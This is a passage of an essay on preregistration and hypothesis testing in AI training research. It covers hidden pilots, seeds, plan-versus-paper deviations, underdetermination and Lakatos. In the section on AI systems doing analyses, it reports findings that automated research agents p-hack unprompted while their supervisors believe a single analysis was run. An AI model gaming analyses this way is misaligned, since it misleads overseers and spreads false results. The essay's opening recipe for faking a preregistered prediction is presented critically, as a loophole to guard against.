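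1. Train one model with a certain reward and another without it. This takes about an hour.
2. Compare the two models on twenty unrelated traits. Even if the reward changed none of them, at least one comparison will probably look significant by chance.
3. Think of a reason why the reward should favour that trait.
4. Delete the models and the logs.
5. Register the trait, the explanation, a threshold a little below the difference already found, and the seed.
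6. Train both models again with that seed, and report a successful prediction.

Every date in the resulting record is genuine, and the registration looks exactly like an honest one.

Step 6 works because a small model trained twice on the same machine with the same seed may turn out almost the same both times. If the researcher had to use new seeds, a chance difference would usually disappear, because it would be no more likely than before to pass a 5 per cent test. Requiring new seeds therefore protects the statistical test even when the researcher has hidden a pilot.

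New seeds don't show whether the explanation came before the result. If the difference in a hidden pilot was real, it will appear again with new seeds, and the researcher will seem to have deduced from a theory what the pilot had already shown. Readers will give the theory as much credit as they gave the group that predicted flattery in March, even though the researcher, like the June group, built it to fit a known result. A hidden pilot therefore does little harm if the question is whether a reward produces a trait, but a lot of harm if the question is whether anyone understood training well enough to foresee it.

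Pilots are a normal part of research and improve most experiments. Cacioli disclosed a pilot that had shown the likely direction of two registered hypotheses, so readers can give those two successes less weight as predictions. They wouldn't know to do this if the pilot had been hidden.

Outsiders can make it harder for researchers to hide training runs. If the researchers use a shared computing cluster, its managers could release their own list of the jobs with the paper. Someone outside the project could also choose the seeds, or the wording of some test prompts, after the registration. Hardly anyone can afford to train a very large model in secret just to make a later prediction look good, but a group could still test the idea on small models and then register a prediction that the large one will behave the same way.

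### Comparing the plan with the paper

Readers who are satisfied with the date still have to check whether the researchers followed their plan. The most useful aid is a list that compares each part of the plan with what happened, and *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) includes one.

The study gave six language models 60 invented medical situations and scored how much important information each answer left out, from 0 (the answer gives the user a workable way forward) to 4 (the model refuses to engage). Many of the situations came in pairs, with a patient asking in one version and a doctor asking about much the same case in the other. Gringras registered eight hypotheses with OSF before the main run. These are the most important differences between the plan and the study:

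| Registered plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Give every answer from the main run a detailed evaluation, and leave out pilot data | The evaluation covered 245 of the 3,600 answers from the main run, and 540 answers from a pilot |
| Use no system prompt | Every model received the instruction "You are a helpful AI assistant." |
| Test the gap between patients and doctors separately for each model | The separate tests went ahead, and Gringras added a combined one |
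| Compare the gaps of the three most and three least safety-trained models with a statistical test | A description of the patterns replaced the test |
| Check the detailed evaluation against physicians, and revise its instructions if the two agreed poorly | Nobody ran this check |

About 69 per cent of the detailed scores (540 of 785) therefore came from data that the plan had ruled out. The main finding is that models leave out more when a patient asks, by an average of 0.38 points (p = 0.003), and that p-value comes from the combined test, which wasn't in the plan. The registered tests found a significant gap for three of the five models in the analysis. (The plan had excluded a sixth, GPT-5.2, from the average because it gave so many empty answers.)

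The missing check matters most because Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the detailed evaluation and was also one of the models it evaluated. Two physicians graded 100 answers, but only seven of these also had a detailed evaluation. Opus gave the seven an average of 1.43 for omitted information, while the physicians gave them 0.14 and 0.00. Seven answers are too few to settle this, but they suggest that Opus was much harsher than the physicians. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, had also scored every answer, and the physicians agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. By Gemini's scores, the average gap between patients and doctors was 0.22. For Opus's own answers, the gap was 0.06 by Gemini's scores and 0.65 by Opus's. The gap probably exists, but its size and the models responsible for it depend heavily on who does the scoring.

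Cochran's study had fewer deviations and needs closer reading. It repeated another researcher's test of a method for telling whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem is right. At each step of its reasoning, the model is made to give five quick final answers, and the program calculates their *entropy*, which is zero when all five agree and higher the more they differ. According to the original study, the answer is more likely to be right if the entropy never rises from one step to the next. Cochran confirmed this on two sets of problems for the model that the registration named as the main test.

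The plan included the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter when researchers test several hypotheses, but the program that analysed the results left it out. When Cochran applied the correction later, every registered verdict stayed the same, because the largest of the four p-values was about 0.000009. The correction still required a choice about how many tests to count, because the plan didn't specify whether a hypothesis tested on two sets of problems counts as one test or two. An earlier version of the paper had corrected for sixteen tests, which was not the registered number.

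Another repair did change a verdict. Cochran had predicted that a filter trained on two features of the model's reasoning would let through fewer wrong answers than the simple rule about entropy if both accepted the same share of answers. But the program didn't keep the shares equal. On the easier set of problems, the rule accepted 59 per cent and the filter 87 per cent, and the filter showed no clear advantage. Many answers had tied scores, so Cochran made the shares equal by breaking ties at random. The prediction then succeeded on both sets of problems.

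This repair brought the analysis closer to the plan, which had always called for equal shares. The tie-breaking procedure left little room for manipulation because it ignored which answers were right and averaged over 100 random draws. But Cochran chose it after seeing the first result, and readers may wonder whether anyone would have looked as hard for a mistake if the first analysis had succeeded. The success seems believable, though it deserves a little less weight than one from the original program.

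Cochran also planned to repeat the work with three seeds and to compare different ways of dividing the reasoning into steps, but did neither. The paper mentions both omissions, but not in its appendix on deviations. The appendix lists four other departures, including a crash that duplicated one record out of several thousand. A reader who wants to know what is missing therefore has to check the registration instead of relying on the appendix.

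*What Does a Harness Repair?* treated its own lapse much more severely. The researchers registered the last of its four studies with OSF, but they did not commit one set of hashes before the first replication call, as they should have. They therefore presented all of that study's results as descriptive, not as tests of a hypothesis. This may be stricter than necessary, since a missing hash doesn't change any result, but it does leave readers with less evidence that the researchers had fixed everything in time.

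A deviation should worry readers most if the researchers decided on it after seeing the results and it changed a verdict. By that standard, Cochran's late correction for multiple tests is harmless and the tie-breaking procedure deserves some caution. The pilot data and the combined test in Gringras's study deserve more caution, because the main finding depends on them.

### Does a failed prediction show that the authors are honest?

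Authors who report many failed predictions may offer them as proof that they hid nothing. The argument has some force in Fukushima's case, where the main prediction failed badly. Even when three quarters of the agents began with the correct answer, the group ended on the correct side in only 28 to 45 per cent of runs. Someone who forged a prediction after the experiment would be unlikely to forge a wrong one, so the failure is fairly good evidence that the file came first.

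This reassurance doesn't extend to the rest of the paper. For a later experiment, Fukushima recorded what each of three explanations implied, and the results fitted the explanation that the groups drift towards agreeing with a claim as it is worded, whether or not it is true. Recording all three was good practice, but readers have only the local time stamp as evidence that this was done beforehand. In a further experiment with a different model, forecasts based on single agents matched the groups' behaviour in 15 of 16 conditions. Fukushima had registered the rule for choosing the claims, but acknowledges calculating the reported forecasts after the groups had run.

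A high rate of failure also does not show that the list of predictions is complete. Suppose a group privately registers 20 predictions, each with a one in five chance of coming true by luck. Four succeed and 16 fail, which is what guessing would produce on average. The group then publishes the four successes with six of the failures and leaves out the other ten. The six published failures make the group look honest, but the four successes look better than they should, because someone guessing would get at least four out of ten right only about 12 per cent of the time.

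Failed predictions are also not always embarrassing. Li and Sreedhar's best-known finding, that a grammatical rule is easier to destroy than to restore, rests on predictions that failed. An author could even add predictions that are likely to fail, to make the list look more daring. Readers need a complete list that was public before the results, so that they can see whether any prediction is missing. If six of ten predictions failed, the theory behind them was wrong six times, even if its author reported them honestly.

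### What psychologists found when they checked

Psychologists have had longer to check whether researchers keep to their plans. *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, a 2024 study led by Olmo van den Akker, compared the plans for 300 preregistered studies with the resulting papers. The plans often lacked details that another researcher would need to carry them out, and researchers often departed from their plans without disclosing it in the paper. The mismatches were mostly in how they collected data, which statistical models they used and which data they excluded.

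In *Preregistration in practice* (2024), van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to report fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither. The preregistered studies did tend to have larger samples, and their authors more often calculated in advance the sample size they needed.

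This result is much less favourable than the one for registered reports, where Scheel and colleagues found far fewer positive results than in ordinary papers. One likely reason is that researchers who only file a plan still have to get the paper published afterwards. But neither comparison was a randomised experiment, and researchers who chose different formats may have been studying different kinds of questions.

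A retraction in 2024 showed that even experts can describe a preregistration wrongly. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023) reported that new findings replicated well when four laboratories used large samples, preregistration and open methods. One of its authors was Brian Nosek, who had also written *The preregistration revolution*. The paper described the work as preregistered, but critics pointed out that the analysis behind its main claim was not. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper, and its editors also objected that the authors had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors accepted that the statement about preregistration was incorrect but disputed the other criticisms.

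The laboratories had registered individual experiments but not the analysis across all of them. Papers about AI training can easily have the same gap. A group might register each of ten training runs and then base its paper's title on an unplanned comparison between them.

### When an AI system does the analysis

All of this is harder to check when the researcher hands the analysis to an AI agent, which can try hundreds of versions in an afternoon. *P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Thomas and colleagues report that automated research systems often do this without anyone telling them to. They cite Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's *The more you automate, the less you see* (2025) and Asher and colleagues' *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026). The person supervising such a system may sincerely believe that it ran only one analysis.

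Software can record every command that an agent runs, which is more than most people record about their own work. A reader could use the log to count the analyses, but would need some assurance that it is complete. Thomas and colleagues suggest making the agent commit to its analysis before the model it will study is available, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the log.

### Waiting for the next model

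Their protocol lets researchers freely try out prompts and settings on existing models, but requires them to run the registered analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards. Most researchers can't run a hidden pilot on the new model, because they can't use it until its developer releases it. The developer's own staff and outsiders with early access could.

Besides searching for AI-written texts among old peer reviews, Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair covering two consecutive days of one person's meals. The team imagined a researcher who had advised people to eat less after the first day and wanted a language model to judge that they ate fewer calories on the second. Nobody had actually given this advice, and calorie intake was lower on the second day in about half the pairs. Thomas and colleagues counted a false finding if the model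 called at least 3 per cent of the reviews AI-written, or judged the second day lower in calories in at least 53 per cent of the diary pairs.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| Number that disappeared on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |
| Share of all usable results that were false findings | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |

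The last row, counted from the results they published for every model, helps to explain why about a quarter of the false findings survived. With the diaries, a combination of prompt and settings that had produced a false finding on one model produced another on the next model in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for all combinations, so choosing a combination because it had worked before was almost useless. Most of the survivors were probably luck, because the threshold was only 53 per cent. A model choosing at random in each of the 100 pairs would reach that about 31 times in 100. Fewer would pass a threshold of 59 per cent, which Thomas and colleagues say corresponds to a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level.

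For the reviews, a false finding carried over to another model in 26 per cent of cases, more than twice the overall rate of 12 per cent. In four of the six that carried over, the model had to label ten reviews at once. A researcher who knows which tricks tend to last could exploit them, so Thomas and colleagues tried two strategies, choosing either the combination with the strongest effect on the latest model or the one that had misled the most models so far. At least 60 per cent of the false findings still disappeared.

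They registered their own test of the protocol with AsPredicted on 25 March 2026, and the first suitable model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. The seven false findings, six of which disappeared, came from the previous model, GPT 5.4. That model had come out shortly before the registration but was missing from its list of pilot models, which is a small irregularity. It didn't make the result look better, because GPT 5.3 Chat, the model before GPT 5.4, had produced five false findings and all five disappeared on Grok 4.20. But seven cases on a single new model are few, and because false findings were rare in general, most of the seven would probably have disappeared anyway.

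The results on Grok 4.20 also show why waiting for a newer model isn't enough. Five of the 22 combinations of task and method produced a false finding on it. A researcher who waited for its release and then searched would have had those five to choose from. A researcher who had already committed to any of the seven that produced a false finding on GPT 5.4 would have had a one in seven chance of getting one on Grok 4.20 too.

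To check whether the safeguard also hid real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55 to 95 per cent of pairs. Testing the next model confirmed these effects about as often as retesting the same model did. The wait for the next model was also short, with a median of about ten days for someone who registered on a random date during the period they studied.

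*What Does a Harness Repair?* calls this a stronger standard than its own. Its researchers froze their rules before the tests, but the models already existed, so the freeze can't rule out that someone had adjusted the rules to suit those models.

### Why it is harder with your own training runs

The protocol depends on a release date that the researcher doesn't control. People who train their own models decide when to train them, and nobody else can tell whether they trained the same model a month earlier. The next commercial model would have an independent release date, but it usually differs from the last one in data, size and rewards at once. If it flatters users more, researchers can't tell which change was responsible. To test a claim about a reward, they need two models that differ only in the reward, and they normally have to train both.

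Researchers could use part of the protocol by registering a fine-tuning experiment and running it on the first suitable open model that someone else releases after they register it. They would still train the two versions themselves, but they could not have tried the experiment on that starting model before registering it. They could have tried it on a similar model, and for a strong effect that might be enough to predict the result.

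Researchers can also leave some runs unexamined, as Li and Sreedhar have done. This protects against explanations that fit only the chance features of the first runs, as long as nobody looks. To avoid relying on trust, researchers could send the unexamined checkpoints to another group, which would evaluate them only after the registration. Or they could name a future lottery draw in the registration and use its numbers as seeds, which would prevent them from registering the outcome of a lucky run and then repeating it. They might still have learned the likely direction of the result from a private pilot with other seeds, so the lottery would protect the statistical test better than it protects the claim to have foreseen the result.

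## Can an adaptive story survive a registered test?

Suppose a group registers the prediction that a chat model trained on users' approval will give flattering reviews to at least 30 per cent of mediocre poems. The group publishes its plan, takes its random seed from a lottery, follows the plan exactly and gets a rate of 40 per cent. The group has been honest and its prediction came true, but its explanation, that training selected flattery because users approve of it, may still be wrong.

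### Rival explanations of the same success

Philosophers speak of *underdetermination* when the evidence doesn't show which of several theories that fit it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground. The games may make them aggressive, aggressive children may like such games more, or bullying or neglect may lead to both.

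At least four explanations could account for the model's flattery. Training may have selected flattery directly, or it may have selected long answers, which have more room for compliments. The base model may already have flattered, or the flattery may be an accident of this one run of reinforcement learning.

The table gives invented flattery rates for four follow-up experiments, assuming each time that only one explanation is true. If none of the explanations applied, the model would flatter on 10 per cent of the poems.

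| Explanation | Approval reward removed | Flatterers filtered out of the pretraining text | New seeds (average) | Approval reward corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training selected flattery | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Side effect of long answers | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Inherited from pretraining | 40% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of the seed | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The chance explanation gives 10 per cent everywhere because each experiment needs a new run, which would probably not repeat the accident.

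All four explanations fit the original result of 40 per cent. A reader who thought them equally likely beforehand should still give each 25 per cent, even though the group registered its prediction. If the group then removes the reward and flattery falls to 10 per cent, the reader can discard inheritance and give the other three a third each. If eight new seeds with the approval reward average 40 per cent, the reader can also discard chance. That leaves selection and the side effect at 50 per cent each, however many more seeds the group runs. Only training with the reward corrected for length can separate them, because it is the only test where their expected results differ, by 30 points.

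The causes may also combine. Suppose approval can only strengthen flattery that the base model already produces. Removing the reward would then lower the rate to 10 per cent, and so would filtering the pretraining text, but new seeds would still average 40 per cent. No row of the table has that pattern. A group that only removed the reward would conclude that training selected flattery, while a group that only filtered the text would conclude that the model inherited it.

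Filtering the text means pretraining a new model, which takes a lot of compute. It also changes the pretraining run, which Chang and colleagues found can matter a great deal by itself, so the group would need other models pretrained on the unfiltered text for comparison. Testing the starting checkpoint takes much less compute, and inherited flattery should already be present there. Side effects have no similarly easy check. Correcting for length rules out length as the explanation, but somebody can still propose warmth or confidence, and each proposal needs its own experiment.

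### Explaining away a failure

Suppose instead that the approval-trained model doesn't flatter. The group can still keep its explanation, for a reason the French physicist Pierre Duhem described in the early twentieth century. As Kyle Stanford explains in *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a hypothesis has observable implications only in combination with other hypotheses. The group's prediction also assumes that users' clicks favoured flattery, that the training found answers the reward favours, that the grader recognises flattery, and that the poems were mediocre. If the prediction fails, either the explanation or at least one of these four assumptions is false, and the group may prefer to blame the grader.

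An editor's introduction to Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* summarises a reply by the philosopher Larry Laudan, who thinks underdetermination is either true but harmless or dramatic but false. People can always save a hypothesis without contradicting themselves, but it doesn't follow that they have good reason to.

How good the reason is depends on how doubtful the other assumptions were. Suppose a reader gives the explanation a probability of one half and is 90 per cent sure of each of the four assumptions. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so even if the explanation is true, the prediction will fail about 34 per cent of the time. Suppose that it would fail 90 per cent of the time if the explanation were false. After a failure, the explanation's probability is

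0.344 / (0.344 + 0.9) ≈ 28 per cent

That is a setback, but it doesn't rule out the explanation. Now suppose validity gates, such as comparing the grader with human readers, have made the reader 99 per cent sure of each assumption. The chance that at least one is false drops to about 4 per cent, and so does the explanation's probability after a failure. Gates make the usual excuses much less believable, but they can't remove Duhem's problem, because nobody can check an assumption they haven't noticed.

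Some added assumptions turn out to be true. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Adams and, independently, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and added an unseen planet. Galle found it by looking where Le Verrier had calculated it would be. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for telling such repairs from excuses. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a revised theory only if it makes predictions its predecessor did not and some of them come true. He called a series of revisions *progressive* if it meets this standard and *degenerating* if it only explains away failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his approach as a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion, which separated science from non-science by whether observations could refute a theory.

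The group might say that its users were mostly experienced writers, who dislike empty praise. This implies that a reward based on beginners' clicks will produce flattery, so the group can register that prediction and train another model to test it. If the group only says that something must have gone wrong in the training, it has added an assumption that leads to no new prediction.

### Carry-through

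We can apply Lakatos's test to *carry-through*, the idea that attention copies information from fixed places in the input whether or not the network needs it. The researcher who trained small networks on mazes added carry-through after the first result contradicted the theory that networks represent only what they need. The revised theory was right about the first request in the web server records but wrong about the running count.

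The addition passes the test because it implied something that the original theory did not, and the implication held in new data. But this success supports only carry-through, which is a claim about how transformers are built, not an adaptive story. It doesn't support the original claim about usefulness, because that claim isn't needed to predict that attention will copy the first request forward. Le Verrier, by contrast, needed Newton's theory to work out where the planet was. The researcher counts three failures for the adaptive part: the starting cell, the running count, and a measure of distance in the maze that the network should have represented but didn't.

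The researcher then dropped the claim about usefulness. That was honest, but it wasn't progress in Lakatos's sense, because the remaining theory predicts less than before.

The successful prediction may also not have been very new. The researcher sees about a 40 per cent chance that carry-through merely restates the known fact that transformers pass information along. The maze result had already shown one feature of this kind persisting. A cruder theory, that trained networks retain nearly everything about their input, would also have been right about both features of the server records. But that theory fits poorly with an unregistered test on Bach's music, in which the network had learned almost nothing about the position of the beat in the bar (a difference of +0.006 from an untrained network).

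A better test would put the same piece of information at a random, unmarked place in each sequence. The cruder theory implies that the network will still retain it. Carry-through gives no reason to expect this, because it covers only information at a distinctive position.

### Easy, vague and numerous predictions

A theory can also survive because its author registered predictions that could hardly fail. Lash and Vandenbroucke, two epidemiologists quoted by Søgaard and colleagues, complain that hypotheses specified in advance "often take little risk".

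A forecast survey can measure how risky a set of predictions is. Suppose a group registers ten predictions and eight come true. Before the run, outsiders who had not heard the group's theory gave eight of the predictions a 90 per cent chance each and the other two a 20 per cent chance each. Those forecasts imply 8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 7.6 successes on average, so a total of eight is unremarkable. Which eight came true matters much more than the total. If they included both unlikely predictions, that result had only a 4 per cent chance according to the outsiders' forecasts, assuming the two are independent. Li and Sreedhar's 22 passes out of 34 would be easier to interpret if they had collected such forecasts.

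Sometimes an honest prediction has to be vague. Danielle Navarro, a psychologist who builds mathematical models of learning and reasoning, writes in the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* that she seldom has strong expectations about an experiment. She thinks researchers with only a mild hunch should register just that. That seems right, as long as readers give the hunch little credit when it succeeds. But Navarro agrees that an analysis plan limits false positives only if it is very specific, and many plans aren't. *The preregistration halo* cites a 2020 review of the American Economic Association's registry, which found that most registrations lacked detail and that only half of the researchers who registered did so before their intervention began.

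Socart, the sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue, warns that registration loses its benefit if researchers register too many hypotheses or keep updating their plans. A stricter significance threshold can deal with the extra false positives, but it won't show which failed predictions matter, so researchers have to name beforehand the predictions their explanation can't do without.

### Whether registration helps when theory is weak

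Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reject two arguments for registration. The first is that it solves statistical problems, such as the false positives that come from many tests. They answer that a test is informative only if the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and that in psychology the match is generally poor. The second is that writing a plan nudges researchers to think harder. They answer that it may prompt more thinking without prompting better thinking, because a registration form doesn't show anyone how to improve a theory. They imagine someone whose random guess about an experiment's outcome happens to be right. Nobody would rely on that person's "theory" for the next experiment, and registering the guess would not improve the theory.

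They first called the paper "Preregistration is redundant, at best". Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who has written papers with several of its authors, went through it sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”* and found ten points of agreement, including that registration doesn't compensate for weak theory. He calls registration "a crutch for a crutch" because it protects statistical inference, itself an aid to science, from human bias. He challenges the critics to name one psychological theory that dictates exactly which comparisons to make. He points out that even astrophysicists commonly hide the real data from the people choosing the analysis. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends registration more modestly, as harm reduction.

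In *Preregistration and Transparency*, Lakens accepts that registration would add nothing if a theory left only one rational way to analyse the data, so the two sides disagree mainly about how often that happens. It hardly ever happens with adaptive stories, which can combine traits, pressures and side effects in dozens of ways. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), quotes a remark that without a theory that predicts what an intervention will do, people have to try it and see. The remark is about psychology, but it also applies to AI training.

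Two of the critics, Donkin and Szollosi, replied to Wagenmakers in *Unpacking the Disagreement*. They dispute his claim that existing data can't rigorously test an explanation made afterwards. They argue that such an explanation usually has implications beyond the fact it was meant to explain, and existing observations may contradict them. If such contradictions never occurred, there would be endless good explanations for everything, yet many advanced sciences don't have even one theory that fits all their observations.

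The group that explained the flattering model in June could test its story the same day. If approval selected for flattery, the recorded clicks should show that users preferred flattering answers to plain ones of the same length, and flattery should rise with approval from checkpoint to checkpoint. Donkin and Szollosi are right that this is a real test, because the story could fail it. But readers would want to know that the group had not already looked at the clicks, and that it did not check ten implications and report two. A registration filed before the group opened the records would help assure them of both.

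Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, defends registration because it lets other people check how severe a test was, but she also maintains that searching through data can produce a well-tested hypothesis. Her example is a search of a DNA database for a criminal. If the database has a million people and each has a one in a billion chance of a false match, about one search in a thousand will produce a false match. False matches are much more likely with adaptive stories. If 80 false explanations each have a one in three chance of fitting a model, about 27 will fit.

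Mayo also sees a tension in the views of Bayesians who defend registration. If a group keeps training models with new seeds until the evidence looks good and then stops, the rate of false alarms rises, but many Bayesians hold that the reason for stopping doesn't change what the data mean. Wagenmakers wrote in 2007 that mathematical analysis contradicts the feeling that such stopping is cheating. His later blog post suggests that he still wants registration because readers see only the data that researchers choose to report, and because people adjust their opinion of a theory once they know it fits. An ideal Bayesian with complete and unbiased data could do without registration.

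### What a test can decide

Navarro, who was also one of Szollosi's co-authors, doubts that statistical methods can choose between scientific theories when all of them are wrong in some way. In *Between the devil and the deep blue sea* (2019), she compares a law that something always happens with a rival that treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n trials with a single failure, the law gives the data a probability of zero, while the rival gives them

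1 / (n(n + 1))

For 100 trials, this is about 0.0001. Because that is more than zero, a standard Bayesian comparison rejects the law with certainty. A sensible scientist would instead keep the law and allow for an occasional exception.

Registered predictions can fail for equally minor reasons. Li and Sreedhar predicted that every model trained on web text would end up preferring "he" to "she", and one run out of nine refuted the prediction. The 15-point threshold in the invented registration is also an extra assumption, because the idea that approval selects flattery doesn't imply any particular number. Navarro therefore prefers to look for patterns that a theory predicts under almost any choice of its adjustable numbers. For example, the group could train models with five strengths of approval reward and predict that flattery will rise at every step. This prediction needs no threshold,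 and the predicted order would occur by chance only once in 120 times.

Success on one task may not carry over to another. Navarro and a colleague found the simplest adequate account of how people judged the similarity of nine coloured shapes. That account was poor at predicting how people sorted the same shapes into categories, because it did not allow for rules such as "circle or not a circle". Likewise, a registered prediction that succeeds with poems is weak evidence about how a model will respond to business plans. Navarro admires theories that lead researchers to phenomena nobody had looked for, which is a harder standard than predicting another run of the same experiment.

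All of this is a reason to register the predictions that matter to the theory, and to examine a failed prediction closely before deciding what it refutes.

In *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020), Mark Rubin reviews 17 arguments and concludes that readers don't need *historical transparency*, a record of what researchers planned, if they have *contemporary transparency*. This means clear reasons for the current hypotheses and analyses, public data, materials and code, and evidence that the conclusions hold up under other analyses and interpretations. On his web page *preregistration criticisms*, he adds that registration directs attention to what particular researchers predicted at a particular time, whereas open data lets anyone examine a finding in ways nobody planned.

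Rubin's conditions would greatly help research on trained models, because a critic with access to the checkpoints, prompts and reward could try another grader or explanation within days. But published files don't include the runs that a group deleted, and a finding about flattery can hold up under every grader even if the group picked flattery from twenty traits.

Lakens offers some evidence that the history matters in practice. Among large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, 17 of 30 published before registration was required found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published after 2000. He warns that the timing doesn't prove registration caused the drop. The comparison also can't show whether open data would have worked as well.

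Rubin (2025) also objects that the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory research has no agreed formal definition. Søgaard and colleagues borrow a hard case from him, in which a researcher sees a result and then finds an old published hypothesis that fits it. The hypothesis came before the data, but the researcher chose it afterwards. For an adaptive story, when the hypothesis was chosen matters more than when it was published, because the literature contains theories that predict almost any behaviour, and finding one that fits is little better than making one up.

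### Leaving room for surprises

The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment were not looking for it, and they might have missed it if they had followed a plan too closely. Navarro has a similar worry about her own work. She builds a model by trying one version after another, so at the start she has no analysis plan to register and can't predict the final model. *Don't Interfere with my Art* describes a Psychonomic Society meeting where some speakers suggested that this kind of work gains little or nothing from registration. Trish Van Zandt, another of Szollosi's co-authors, fears that registration will even make exploration less transparent.

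Navarro's alternative is an open notebook, a public repository that records each small decision as she makes it. Other people can return to any of those decisions, build the model she didn't build and compare it with hers. This would suit researchers who train models, since their code and settings are already in files. It also gives critics a list of the rivals that the researcher considered and abandoned, which a registration lacks.

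Lakens doesn't ask for registration here either, because he thinks its unique value is limited to research that aims to test predictions severely. For other research, he recommends sharing data and a lab notebook. He also accepts some departures from a registered plan. If psychologists forgot to plan for participants who turn up drunk, for example, excluding them makes the test more severe. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, a defence by Nosek and colleagues, concedes that respecting both the plan and what actually happened takes good judgement.

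A plan does harm if it leaves researchers with no honourable way to report a surprise. Søgaard and colleagues imagine that Ann and Bob both expect a certain training technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a different technique does better and presents this, somewhat vaguely, as what she expected. Bob gets the same result but keeps trying new data sets until his favoured technique wins. Socart thinks Ann's approach is better for science. Zeny answers that Ann could relabel her finding as exploratory and would then have nothing to disguise. One of the paper's reviewers suggested also having researchers report the registered result before they register a new hypothesis, so that they can't hide the failure.

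An exploratory finding then needs a test on new data. Choi says psychologists follow this rule, treating such findings as provisional until an independent data set confirms them. For a claim about training, the independent data come from new training runs. Suppose a new kind of fine-tuning changes five of a model's traits, and a group compares 100 traits, including those five, before and after it. Each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a change where there is none.

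| Stage | Real changes found | False alarms | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4 | 4.75 | 54% |
| After a test on fresh runs | 3.2 | 0.24 | 7% |

The group loses some real effects at each stage and has to pay for a second set of runs. A laboratory that can afford only one run of a very large model can't do this, so it should leave its finding labelled as exploratory.

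Repeating the same training with new seeds can show only that the trait wasn't an accident of the first run, because selection, a side effect and inheritance would all make it come back. The group will learn more from the second set of runs if it also changes something that should affect the trait differently depending on which explanation is right, such as the length correction in the reward, and registers what each explanation predicts before training begins.
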